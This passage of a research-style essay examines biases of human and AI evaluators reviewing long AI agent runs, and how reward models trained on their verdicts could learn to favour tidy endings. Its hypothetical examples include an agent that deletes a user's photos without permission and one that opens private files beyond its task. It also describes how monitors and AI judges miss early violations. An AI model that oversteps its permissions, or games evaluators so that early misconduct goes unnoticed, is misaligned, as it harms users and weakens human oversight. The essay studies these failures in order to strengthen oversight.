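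That is at least 15 times the length of the video. At that rate, a 20-minute recording would take five hours or more. Even with this much care, all three annotators gave the same answer in only 26% to 38% of cases, depending on the question. Feng and colleagues found that their automatic scores matched human judgments better when all three annotators agreed than when only two did.

Evaluators of long conversations may need to know what someone said several sessions earlier. *G-Long* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory system for chatbots on multi-session conversations. In a human evaluation of 50 samples, people preferred this system to three alternatives in 52% to 64% of comparisons. If each sample counts as one vote, chance alone could move these figures by about 14 percentage points either way. Researchers may have to accept small samples like this when each judgment takes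 a lot of reading.

### A protocol for two one-hour recordings

Suppose two agents each spend an hour preparing a travel budget from a large folder of receipts. The following protocol is untested, but it would let an evaluator watch both recordings in full without having to remember an hour of work.

1. The researchers write down the rule for the verdict. The evaluator reads the task and scores a few short clips from other runs, both good and bad, for practice. ITU similarly starts its sessions with about five clips whose scores do not count.
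2. The evaluator watches the first recording and pauses every 10 minutes. At each pause, they score the last 10 minutes from 0 to 5 and note what the agent did, with the times of important actions and errors.
3. They do the same with the second recording. Half of the evaluators start with A and half with B.
4. They check both finished budgets, read all their notes and look for faults that span more than one stretch. They may replay any moment.
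5. They apply the rule. A run with a serious uncorrected error, such as a wrong total, loses to a run without one. Otherwise the higher average score wins, and a gap of less than 0.25 is a tie.

One evaluator's record might look like this:

| Minutes | A | Note on A | B | Note on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 4 | Enters hotel, €420, from booking email | 3 | Opens many receipts twice |
| 10–20 | 4 | Fast, no errors seen | 3 | Misreads a date, then corrects it |
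| 20–30 | 4 | Enters all train tickets | 4 | Enters all train tickets |
| 30–40 | 4 | Flags an unreadable receipt | 4 | Enters hotel, €420, from invoice |
| 40–50 | 4 | Enters hotel, €420, from invoice | 4 | Skips booking email as a duplicate |
| 50–60 | 3 | Slow to save the file | 3 | Slow to format the table |
| Average | 3.83 | | 3.50 | |

If the evaluator gave only one verdict at the end, the events in the first recording would be 90 minutes old on average and those in the second 30 minutes old. When the evaluator pauses to score along the way, the events in both are 5 minutes old on average at scoring. If each pause takes 2 minutes and the final check takes 15, the session lasts 2 hours 39 minutes, about a third longer than the recordings themselves.

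Some biases would remain. A mistake at minute 19 is fresher in memory at the next pause than one at minute 11. Researchers could reduce this effect by having half of the evaluators pause at minutes 5, 15, 25 and so on. Evaluators may also keep to their early scores, as people at the virtual garage sale did if they had judged the boxes on the first day.

### Faults that only the whole reveals

Average scores can mislead because a run can be good in every part and still fail as a whole. In the example, agent A entered the same hotel bill twice, once from the booking email and once from the invoice. Each entry was accurate, and each 10-minute stretch may have deserved its score of 4. Yet A's budget is €420 too high, and A would still win if the average alone decided the verdict.

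An agent can also forget an early instruction or gradually drift from the task. These faults are harder to see when the output is split into smaller parts, and an evaluator who concentrates on scoring each part may stop following the whole.

But the average does not have to decide the winner. In step 4, the evaluator reads two notes about a €420 hotel, from entries about 40 minutes apart in the recording. Without notes, they would have had to remember the first entry for that long. Once they find the duplicate, B wins under the rule.

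This only works if the evaluator wrote down both entries, and they could not know in the first 10 minutes that the hotel would matter. Checking the finished budget against the receipts would catch the error anyway. But it would not catch an agent that opened a few more private files than the task required in each stretch, because opening them leaves no trace in the budget.

The final check also lets the evaluator's general impression, and its biases, affect the verdict again. To limit this, the researchers could let the check change the result only when the evaluator names a fault and says when it occurred, so that someone else can confirm it. An evaluator who feels that A was worse but can't say why would then have to accept the result of the scores, even though that feeling may sometimes be right.

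## Is weighting the ending an error, and what does a model learn from it?

The protocol for one-hour recordings gives each 10-minute segment the same weight. This corrects for evaluators who overrate the ending because it is fresh in their minds, but it could also discard something they were right to notice.

The last minutes of a run often show whether the agent finished the job, what state it left the user's files in and whether its work was getting better or worse. An agent that misreads a date at minute 3 of a 20-minute budgeting task has 17 minutes to correct it, but an error made at minute 18 will probably stay in the budget. An evaluator who penalises the late mistake more heavily may simply be judging the result.

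The final result is a coarse measure, though. Diaz (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, compared recorded runs by AI agents across several benchmarks. About 75% of the comparisons were ties when only final success counted, and 50% were ties when partial progress also counted. Also counting how soon each agent made progress reduced ties to about 35%. No people judged these runs, so the figures don't measure how much the detail missing from the final result matters to evaluators.

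### Judging by regret

Most methods for learning from comparisons assume that every step of a run earns a reward and that evaluators compare the totals:

ln [ P(A preferred) / P(B preferred) ] = (sum of A's step rewards) − (sum of B's step rewards)

This is the Bradley–Terry model with each quality score replaced by a total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that totals leave out important information about where a clip starts and ends. In one example, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while another car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the second car's total, but the approach to the wall does not lower the first car's, so the totals favour the car about to crash.

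Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. If every action has a predictable result, the formula is:

regret = *V*<sub>start</sub> − (sum of step rewards + *V*<sub>end</sub>)

*V*<sub>start</sub> is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from the start of the clip onward, and *V*<sub>end</sub> is the total it would earn from the end onward. The log-odds of preferring A are B's regret minus A's.

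Suppose a delivery van is 10 steps from its destination and loses one point per step. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the destination, so its regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. In another, it takes two steps away and ends up 12 steps from the destination, so its regret is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. The van loses two points in both clips, but most people would surely prefer the first.

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who first learned a delivery game with rewards shown as dollar amounts and then compared pairs of clips. The prediction error (cross-entropy loss) was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the totals model, against 0.69 for random guessing. The regret model therefore assigned a typical probability of about 57% to the answers people chose, and the totals model about 54%. Even when the difference between the clips' totals stayed the same,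 people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more.

This supports paying attention to the state in which a clip ends, but not giving late events extra weight just because they are late. Regret measures a mistake by how much it worsens the best result still available, regardless of when it happens.

If actions have predictable results, the difference between the two models also disappears when both runs start from the same point and continue until the task is over. *V*<sub>start</sub> is then the same for both runs and *V*<sub>end</sub> is zero, so only each run's sum of rewards matters. Comparing two finished travel budgets comes close to this case. A wrong total in a budget can still decide the verdict by adding a large penalty to the sum, even if the ending gets no extra weight.

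### Moving the mistake without changing the result

The extra penalty that viewers gave late faults in the television experiments is harder to defend as sensible judgment, because a few seconds of poor picture have no lasting effect, unlike a wrong total. Viewers may have taken a late fault as a sign that the picture was getting worse, but they were rating only the clip they had already seen.

Researchers could separate the two explanations for agents by extending the test suggested earlier, in which an agent misreads a date on either the second or the nineteenth of 20 unrelated receipts. In one version of each recording, the agent would correct the date during a final check. In the other, the wrong date would stay in the budget.

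Evaluators who care only about the result should rate the two versions with a correct budget equally, and likewise the two with a wrong budget. If they rate the version with the late misreading lower even though the budgets are identical, the position of the misreading has affected their rating.

That could still be sensible, because an evaluator may think that an agent which slips on the nineteenth receipt is becoming careless and would do worse on a longer job. Researchers could therefore ask separately how good this run was and how well the agent would handle the next 20 receipts. An evaluator who is only predicting future performance should change just the second answer. If the first changes too, end-weighting has affected their judgment of the work they saw.

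### What a reward model learns

A reward model that adds up step rewards cannot represent an evaluator who gives the last steps more weight. In an appendix, Bewley and Lecue explain that the sum requires people to assess each step independently and then add up all the steps accurately, with equal weights. They name the peak-end rule as one reason people might not do this, and add that people may judge what an agent nearly did or what they expect it to do next. In their view, researchers use the sum because it is simple and mathematically convenient, not because there is good psychological evidence for it.

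Suppose agents make two kinds of mistake. They open private files the task does not require, usually early, while exploring the folder. They also save the budget under the wrong name, usually at the end. Suppose both mistakes are equally bad, and each would lower an agent's log-odds of winning by 0.5 if evaluators weighted every part of the run equally.

Suppose evaluators give the four quarters of a run weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 instead of 0.25 each. The penalty for opening a private file in the first quarter then falls to 0.5 × 0.1/0.25 = 0.2, while the penalty for a wrong file name in the last quarter rises to 0.5 × 0.4/0.25 = 0.8. The reward model weights the quarters equally, so it can fit the votes only by treating the wrong name as four times as bad as opening the private file.

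This reward model penalizes opening three private files by 0.6 in total and one wrong name by 0.8, so an agent trained with it would gain by opening the files to avoid the wrong name. The true penalties are 1.5 for the files and 0.5 for the name.

The size of this distortion depends on how closely the type of mistake is tied to its position. If 70% of private-file openings happen in the first quarter and 30% in the last, and the reverse holds for wrong names, the model learns a penalty of roughly 0.38 for opening private files and 0.62 for wrong names. If both mistakes are equally likely at any point, the two penalties are about the same.

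Short excerpts taken at random from a run should therefore reduce the problem, since an event from the end of the run can fall anywhere in an excerpt. The one- or two-second clips that Christiano, Leike and colleagues used may have given some protection. Developers lose that protection when they show evaluators whole runs to help them spot faults that develop slowly.

Language models are a somewhat different case. Knox and colleagues point out that in the best-known work on training them from human preferences, each segment is a single step. Rewards are therefore not summed over steps, so an evaluator's preference can't be attributed to the wrong step. But a reward model that reads a whole transcript and predicts the evaluator's verdict could learn directly that evaluators prefer good endings.

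Developers can also mistake votes based on regret for comparisons of totals. The "reward" they then learn measures how each action compares with the best one available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this mistake. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead studies how to change the way people judge. It also notes that researchers can derive the main method for fine-tuning language models on human feedback by assuming that people judge by either totals or regret.

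### Why random order does less harm

Presentation order distorts votes differently from end-weighting. When researchers randomise the order, each type of mistake appears about equally often in the first and second recordings, so a strong order effect shrinks the learned penalties for both types together. The table compares the two distortions, using the strongest order effect from the earlier counterbalancing example (δ = −2).

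| What affects the votes | Learned cost of opening a private file (early) | Learned cost of a wrong file name (late) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bias | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Strong order effect, random order | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Extra weight on late quarters | 0.20 | 0.80 |

If outputs are shown in random order, the reward model can still learn that the two mistakes are equally bad despite the order effect, but it needs more votes because order decides many of them. End-weighting leads the model to the wrong ratio, and more votes only make that wrong estimate more precise. Random order can still leave an error in one direction if the order effect differs between types of output, as it would with asymmetrical carryover.

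Noise in the votes also harms training. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, replaced human evaluators with simulated teachers that had various flaws. The two training methods it tested often performed poorly when a teacher's answers were partly random, including when the teacher gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.

One of the simulated teachers is "myopic" and gives each step only 0.9 times the weight of the step after it. In a clip of 50 steps, the last 10 have about 65% of the total weight. Reward models that learn from this teacher still assume equal weights, which is the mismatch in the example above. *RIME* (2024), a later paper on learning from noisy preferences, uses the same teacher. These simulations let researchers study the effects of end-weighting easily, but they assume the factor of 0.9 rather than measuring it in people.

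### Letting the reward depend on history

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, dropped the assumption that people judge each step separately. In their model, the reward for a step also depends on a hidden state, a running summary of what has happened so far:

total = sum of *R*(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>, *h*<sub>t+1</sub>)

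Here *s*<sub>t</sub> is the situation at step *t*, *a*<sub>t</sub> is the agent's action, and *h*<sub>t+1</sub> is the hidden state after that step. In one of the five tasks, reaching a treasure earns a reward only if the agent has already picked up a key. A model that sees only the agent's current position cannot predict whether reaching the treasure will earn a reward, but a model with a hidden state can learn to record whether the agent has picked up the key.

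Early and colleagues found that such models could reconstruct the rewards accurately, and that agents trained with them performed well. The labels were computer-generated scores for whole runs, so the experiments did not test whether the models could capture how people judge.

The hidden state could also represent an evaluator's mood, memory or bias, which makes the model more realistic but doesn't settle whether a late mistake deserves extra weight. Having the key is a good reason to value the treasure differently, but an evaluator's fading memory shouldn't change how much an early mistake counts. A flexible enough model could learn both effects from the same verdicts, and an agent trained on it would then optimize for the bias along with the real preference. Developers would need something like the test with four recordings to decide which effect to remove.

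Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tested an idea based on the peak-end rule. They used 876 corrections from a dataset in which 120 people watched a robot arm pick up and place objects, and could stop it and correct its movement. The researchers compared two accounts of how the perceived value of the robot's behaviour changes before a person steps in. In one account it falls steadily, and in the other it rises to a peak and then drops.

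Models based on steady decline predicted the time left before a correction with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.11 seconds for models based on peak-and-drop. They were also better at inferring the goal people had in mind, with an error score of 0.159 against 0.239, though the margins of error for those two scores overlap slightly.

This is only weak evidence against the peak-end rule. The rule concerns remembered experiences, while these people were deciding when to interrupt a robot in front of them. Wang and Fitzgerald also did not train a robot with the learned values, so the study does not show how either account would affect the robot's behaviour.

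### Systems that favour endings on purpose

Some researchers design systems to account for uneven weighting. *Alignment in Time* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) presents APEMO, which selects where in a run a language model should use extra computation. It detects signs of trouble, such as repetition or drift from the topic, and directs repairs at the worst moments and the ending while keeping total computation under a fixed limit.

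In 20 test runs of eight turns each, APEMO raised average quality by about 14% compared with a simpler method based on the peak-end rule, and cost about 6% more. The models had only about 1.5 to 2 billion parameters. Automatic scores stood in for quality, frustration and willingness to use the system again. One of the quality measures counts only the best turn and the last two, so it favours a system that concentrates on endings. No people judged the results, so whether users would notice any improvement is untested.

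*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) applies uneven weights to scoring instead. It gives each turn of a conversation a quality score between 0 and 1, based on the turn's relevance and its consistency with earlier turns. Each turn weighs about 10.5% more than the one before, so the last of 20 turns counts 6.7 times as much as the first. The system then raises the weighted average if quality is rising and lowers it if quality is falling.

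Suppose one 20-turn conversation improves steadily from 0.51 to 0.89, and another declines from 0.89 to 0.51. Both have a plain average of 0.70. The recency weights change this to 0.76 for the first and 0.64 for the second. The trend adjustment then adds 0.10 to the first and subtracts 0.10 from the second, for final scores of 0.86 and 0.54. In this example, the trend adjustment changes each score by more than the recency weights do (0.10 compared with 0.06).

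Shil and Samui compared their scores with human ratings. On a benchmark of long conversations, the correlation was 0.74 with recency weights and 0.70 with a plain average. Giving later turns more weight therefore seems to help predict how people rate a conversation. That could be because people overweight the ending, or because serious contradictions can't appear until there are earlier statements to contradict. We can't tell which from agreement with human ratings, because a scoring system that copied a human bias would also agree with people more closely.

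None of these works shows a trained model exploiting evaluators' extra weight on endings. APEMO comes closest, but its designers, rather than a model trained on human votes, chose where to direct the effort. Researchers could test for this exploitation by training one agent on overall verdicts and another on scores that evaluators gave every few minutes, using the same recordings. If the first agent made more early mistakes than the second but finished just as well, the extra weight on endings would be a likely cause.

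## How do these biases affect people who oversee long-running AI agents?

If people give too much weight to how a run ends, an agent trained on their judgments could learn to finish neatly regardless of what it did earlier. The same bias can mislead people who check agents for misconduct, because an agent's worst action may come early in a long run and leave no trace in the result.

Suppose two agents each take 300 steps to build a travel budget from a folder of receipts. At step 20, agent A deletes a folder of the user's photos without permission, to free up disk space. It then works carefully and finishes with a correct, well-formatted budget. Agent B asks before it changes anything and also gets the budget right, but it leaves three half-finished drafts on the desktop and ends with a rambling message. Most users would prefer to have B work on their computer.

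An evaluator who spends 10 seconds on each step needs 50 minutes per agent. If they review A first, they see A's deletion about 97 minutes before they choose and B's untidy ending seconds before. If they review B first, they see the deletion 47 minutes before they choose and B's ending about 50 minutes before.

The evaluator may prefer A because they never noticed the deletion, because they noticed it but then partly forgot it, or because they decided that the good work afterwards outweighed it. These failures need different remedies, and the verdict alone does not show which one occurred.

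An evaluator can prefer A even without forgetting the deletion. Suppose the evaluator would give every step of A's run 5 out of 5, except for a 0 for the deletion at step 20, and would give B 5 for the first 280 steps and 3 for the last 20. Averaged over all steps, A scores 4.98 and B scores 4.87, so A wins. Extra weight on late steps widens A's lead. The peak-end rule would help here, since the average of the worst and last steps is 2.5 for A and 3 for B. But if the evaluator missed the deletion, A would score 5 and win under that rule too.

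### Do people notice less towards the end?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people are more likely to notice the same violation at some points in a long agent trajectory than at others. The closest evidence comes from code review, in which programmers check a colleague's changes before adding them to a project. Review tools usually list changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top.

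*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) from 138 Java projects. Files listed later in a pull request received fewer comments, even after the researchers accounted for the size of the changes, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test. The correlation between position and number of comments was weak, at −0.20.

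Fewer comments could mean that later files had fewer problems, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They asked 106 participants to review five short files, with one bug in the first file and a different bug in the last. They swapped these two files for about half of the participants. The participants didn't know beforehand that the researchers had planted bugs.

| Bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
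|---|---|---|
| A discount rule that left out one group of customers | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| A missing "break" command | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

When the discount bug came first, 34 participants found it and 22 missed it. When it came last, 18 found it and 32 missed it, a 64% drop in the odds of finding it. The difference for the missing command could easily be chance (*p* = 0.35). Participants also kept the first file on screen longer, for an average of 8.6 minutes against 6.1 for the last. Yet almost three-quarters said the discount bug's position had not affected whether they found it, so asking evaluators whether they paid equal attention throughout may not reveal much.

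Perhaps detection of the discount bug fell more because reviewers had to compare the code with its written description, but could spot the missing command from the code alone. An unauthorised deletion is more like the discount bug, since an evaluator has to compare the action with what the user allowed. This is a guess based on only two bugs.

Later files also received fewer comments in an industry study, but the correlation was only −0.12. In *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023) collected 51,566 reviews from IntelliJ IDEA, a large commercial programming tool, and analysed the 9,475 that suited their comparison.

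It is less clear whether reviewers miss more bugs as a result. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects in *Does Order Matter?*. Programmers later had to fix bugs in 56.7% of files at position 1 and 61.5% of files at position 30. But only pull requests with at least 30 files have a position 30, and very large ones had more bugs anyway, so position may not explain the whole difference.

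The number of files was more clearly linked to attention. Each extra file was associated with 8.7% lower odds that any given file received a comment. At that rate, the odds for a file in a set of 15 are about 60% lower than in a set of 5. If people who evaluate agents behave similarly, they would pay less attention to every part of a longer record, including the beginning.

### Attention and memory pull in opposite directions

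Code reviewers can write a comment as soon as they see a bug, so these results mostly reflect what reviewers notice rather than what they remember. Someone evaluating a 300-step run is subject both to falling attention, which favors early events, and to fading memory, which favors late ones. We can't tell from either effect alone which part of the run will count for more.

Suppose people notice a violation 61% of the time when it occurs near the start of a run and 36% of the time when it occurs near the end, as with the discount bug. Suppose also that half of those who notice the early violation still consider it when they choose, compared with five in six of those who notice the late one. The violation then affects about 30% of verdicts in either position. A researcher who looked only at verdicts would find no effect of position, even though attention and memory were both strongly biased.

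Attention may also fall more slowly than this, or not at all. Viewers in a study by Aldridge and colleagues showed no sign of tiring over 24 minutes of television. A record of an agent sorting receipts is duller than television, but an evaluator who knows the agent might do something dangerous may stay alert longer.

### People disagree about where a run went wrong

Even when people know that a run failed, they often disagree about which step caused the failure. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed agent runs with an average of 156 steps. Computer science graduate students looked for the root cause of each failure, defined as the earliest decisive error that was still uncorrected at the end. In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. A later check corrected the food budget but not the hotel prices. The median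 run continued for 48 steps after its root cause, and 28% continued for more than 100.

At least two people judged each of 294 runs, giving 310 pairs of judgments. The two people chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. They had the complete record and AI-written summaries to help them navigate it, and they knew the run had failed.

This shows that the task is difficult, but not that order biases people's answers. Zhang and colleagues did not move errors to test whether people found them more easily in one place than another. Two people can also disagree about which error was decisive without any order bias, for instance when one agent gives a bad instruction and another carries it out. An order bias would shift answers in a consistent direction, such as toward steps that come after the real cause, and disagreement between two people doesn't show such a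 shift.

An evaluator comparing agents A and B is worse off in one respect, because both runs produced a correct budget and so nothing prompts the evaluator to look for an error.

### How long the records are now

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tests AI judges on 166 hours of recorded computer work, done by people rather than agents. The median item has 121 steps, and 83 of the 1,373 items have at least 200. To create failures, the researchers paired each recording with the instruction for a slightly different task.

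One of their categories, "Bad Side Effect", covers runs that reach the goal but cause harm or risk along the way, much like agent A's deletion. In a 195-step example, the agent published some text that the instruction had not requested, and the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 still judged the run a success. In the harder part of the test, the best AI judge, GPT-5.5, accepted 72% of the successful runs and rejected 90% of the failed ones.

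Human reviewers spent 212.5 hours confirming that 850 recordings did not satisfy the instructions paired with them. They took an average of 15 minutes per recording, longer than the recordings' average length of about 12 minutes.

Some agent runs are too long for a person to read in full. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent attempted a machine-learning research project with the help of 79 sub-agents. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person would need about 650 hours to read that much text, at three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute.

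Transect is a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that turns a long agent run into a report on a single timeline. AI models divide the run into labeled phases, and each label links to the part of the transcript it describes. An evaluator can see early and late phases together and reopen the original text instead of relying on memory.

This should help with fading memory, but what evaluators notice will depend partly on the labels. If a model labelled steps 15 to 40 of agent A's run "organising files", an evaluator might have no reason to open them. Pilditch and colleagues warn that the labels can be wrong even when several models agree on them. The labels for sub-agents also describe what the main agent asked them to do, which may differ from what they did.

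### Do AI judges avoid the problem?

The order of the options can affect an AI judge's choice, even though the judge doesn't get tired or take breaks between records. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked three small language models to choose between similar CVs and between paint colours for a child's room. The models tended to favour the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones, although the point at which the preference switched varied.

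Yin and colleagues knew of no such switch in people, but Koh's music listeners had shown one in the opposite direction. An AI judge and a human evaluator could therefore disagree about two good outputs only because their order biases differ.

The order effect overrode weak preferences as well as breaking ties. For example, if a model values one colour at 5 and another at 5.1, but adds 0.2 to whichever comes first, it will choose the lower-valued colour whenever that colour comes first. At the minimum randomness setting, the models chose by position at least 98% of the time in every group of colours. When the researchers allowed more randomness and repeated the questions, the models showed real preferences between colours in 8 of 12 cases.

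These models are old, and some newer judges do much better. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), swapping two answers changed only 1.4% to 2.6% of verdicts from models that reason before they answer, compared with 29.3% for a smaller model, Claude Haiku. But order can still affect strong models when the material is harder to judge. *CodeHOI* (2026) had four current models compare computer-generated scenes of hands handling objects, and swapping the scenes changed between 11.7% and 20.0% of their preferences, with the highest rate for Claude Opus 5.5.

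The direction of the order bias also depends on the judge. The models in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) chose whichever response came first, in both orders, in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever text came second both times in 794 comparisons and whichever came first both times in only one. Researchers can't correct for this with a single figure for all AI judges, but they can run each comparison in both orders, which is much cheaper than asking a person to spend another 100 minutes on the same pair.

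Swapping the order of the two records does not help if an AI judge misses events in a particular part of each one. In *Order Matters*, Ianaro and colleagues (2026) tested models on sequences of five or six pictures, such as the steps for frying an egg. They replaced some pictures with ones from another recipe or swapped two steps. They report that the models detected replacement pictures best at the start of a sequence and swapped steps slightly better towards the end. But accuracy was often close to chance, and one model did best when the replacement picture came last. A separate study, *Order Matters!*, found a larger effect when language models searched Java code for bugs. Their accuracy was 57% when the faulty parts came first and 20% when they came last.

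Neither experiment used anything like a 300-step agent run, so developers would have to test how well their AI judge handles the deletion at step 20.

### Can evaluators just search the record?

An evaluator with a written record doesn't have to remember everything in it. A search for delete commands would find agent A's deletion in seconds, whether it came at step 20 or step 280.

This works for faults the evaluator can describe in advance. The same search would miss an agent that destroyed the photos by saving other files over them. It would also return every permitted deletion, each of which the evaluator would have to check against what the user had allowed.

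An overseer who has the whole record can still miss a violation in it. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gave an AI judge the transcripts of more than 2,000 agent runs, including every action, along with the code that defined the grading rules. The judge missed 12 of 27 safety violations that the full grading system had caught by automatically matching the details of the agents' actions against fixed rules. It still missed all 12 when it was also given the system's logs. An automatic check is therefore safer than a judge for violations that are easy to define, such as deleting files outside a permitted folder.

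Search is less useful for an overall verdict. Whether an agent was careful or asked sensible questions depends on dozens of small events, and no search term will find them all. The evaluator will probably answer from a general impression, shaped by what they noticed and remember. People may also not bother to look back, just as Hu and colleagues' participants seldom reopened pictures.

### Testing evaluators with planted faults

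Organisations that rely on human oversight can measure these biases by planting faults, as Fregnan and colleagues did with code. For example, an organisation could take a clean 300-step run and make three more versions, with the same unauthorised deletion at step 20 in one, step 150 in another and step 280 in the third. Each evaluator would see only one of the four versions.

The clean version matters because some evaluators will report violations that aren't there. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted single faults in short runs by a customer-support agent, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. For four types of fault, the agent's final reply to the customer stayed the same. An AI judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often, so it had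 detected nothing. Without the clean runs, its results would have looked like partial success. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

The rest of the record has to fit the planted fault. If the photos are still there at step 150, an evaluator may conclude that the deletion failed. Mohammadi avoided such contradictions by replaying each edited run, so that the later results reflected the change. In long runs, an early deletion also leaves more time for someone to notice that the folder is missing, so researchers could delete a folder that the agent never lists again.

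Researchers could distinguish failing to notice a violation from forgetting it by asking evaluators to report any violations at regular pauses, as in the protocol for one-hour recordings, and then give a verdict at the end. If few people report the deletion at the next pause, the problem is attention. If most report it but still choose agent A, they have either forgotten it or given it little weight, and asking them at the end to list any violations they remember would show which. Some evaluators should work without pauses, since the pauses may make people more attentive.

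Such a test is practical if the effect is large. Detecting a fall from 61% to 36% takes about 60 evaluators per position, with the same 80% chance of detection and 5% significance level as before. At 50 minutes per run, the two positions together take about 100 hours. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes about 390 evaluators per position and 650 hours in total.

Evaluators should also answer separate questions about conduct and outcome, such as whether the agent did anything it had no permission to do, and at which step, and how good the finished budget is. Agent A would fail on conduct and do well on outcome, while B would pass on conduct and lose a little for its untidy ending. The organisation can decide in advance that good work does not make up for a serious violation, instead of leaving each evaluator to weigh the two from memory.

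Mohammadi's results suggest that the wording of the question matters even when the judge has all the evidence. When the AI judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, its flag rate was 69 percentage points higher for the faults that left the reply unchanged than for clean runs. When it was told to check each step, the gap was 100 points. People may respond differently, but an evaluator asked only "Which result is better?" has little reason to mention the photos.

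*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits set for them, has a useful rule for combining checks:

violation = *M* + (1 − *M*) × *J*

*M* is 1 if an automatic check finds a violation and 0 otherwise, and *J* is the same for an AI judge. If *M* is 1, the result is 1 regardless of *J*. If *M* is 0, the result is *J*, but to report a violation the judge has to identify the action and the limit it broke. A human evaluator could take the judge's place and add violations that the automatic check missed, but the deletion would still count as a violation even if agent A's ending made a good impression.

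Organisations should report detection rates by position as well as overall. An overall rate of 60% could mean 60% throughout, or 85% in the first third of a run, 60% in the middle and 35% in the last third. In the second case, an organisation could brief some evaluators on the earlier parts and have them start with the last third, so that each part of the run gets someone's fresh attention. If people notice early violations but leave them out of their verdicts, a list of the reported violations next to the final question would work better.
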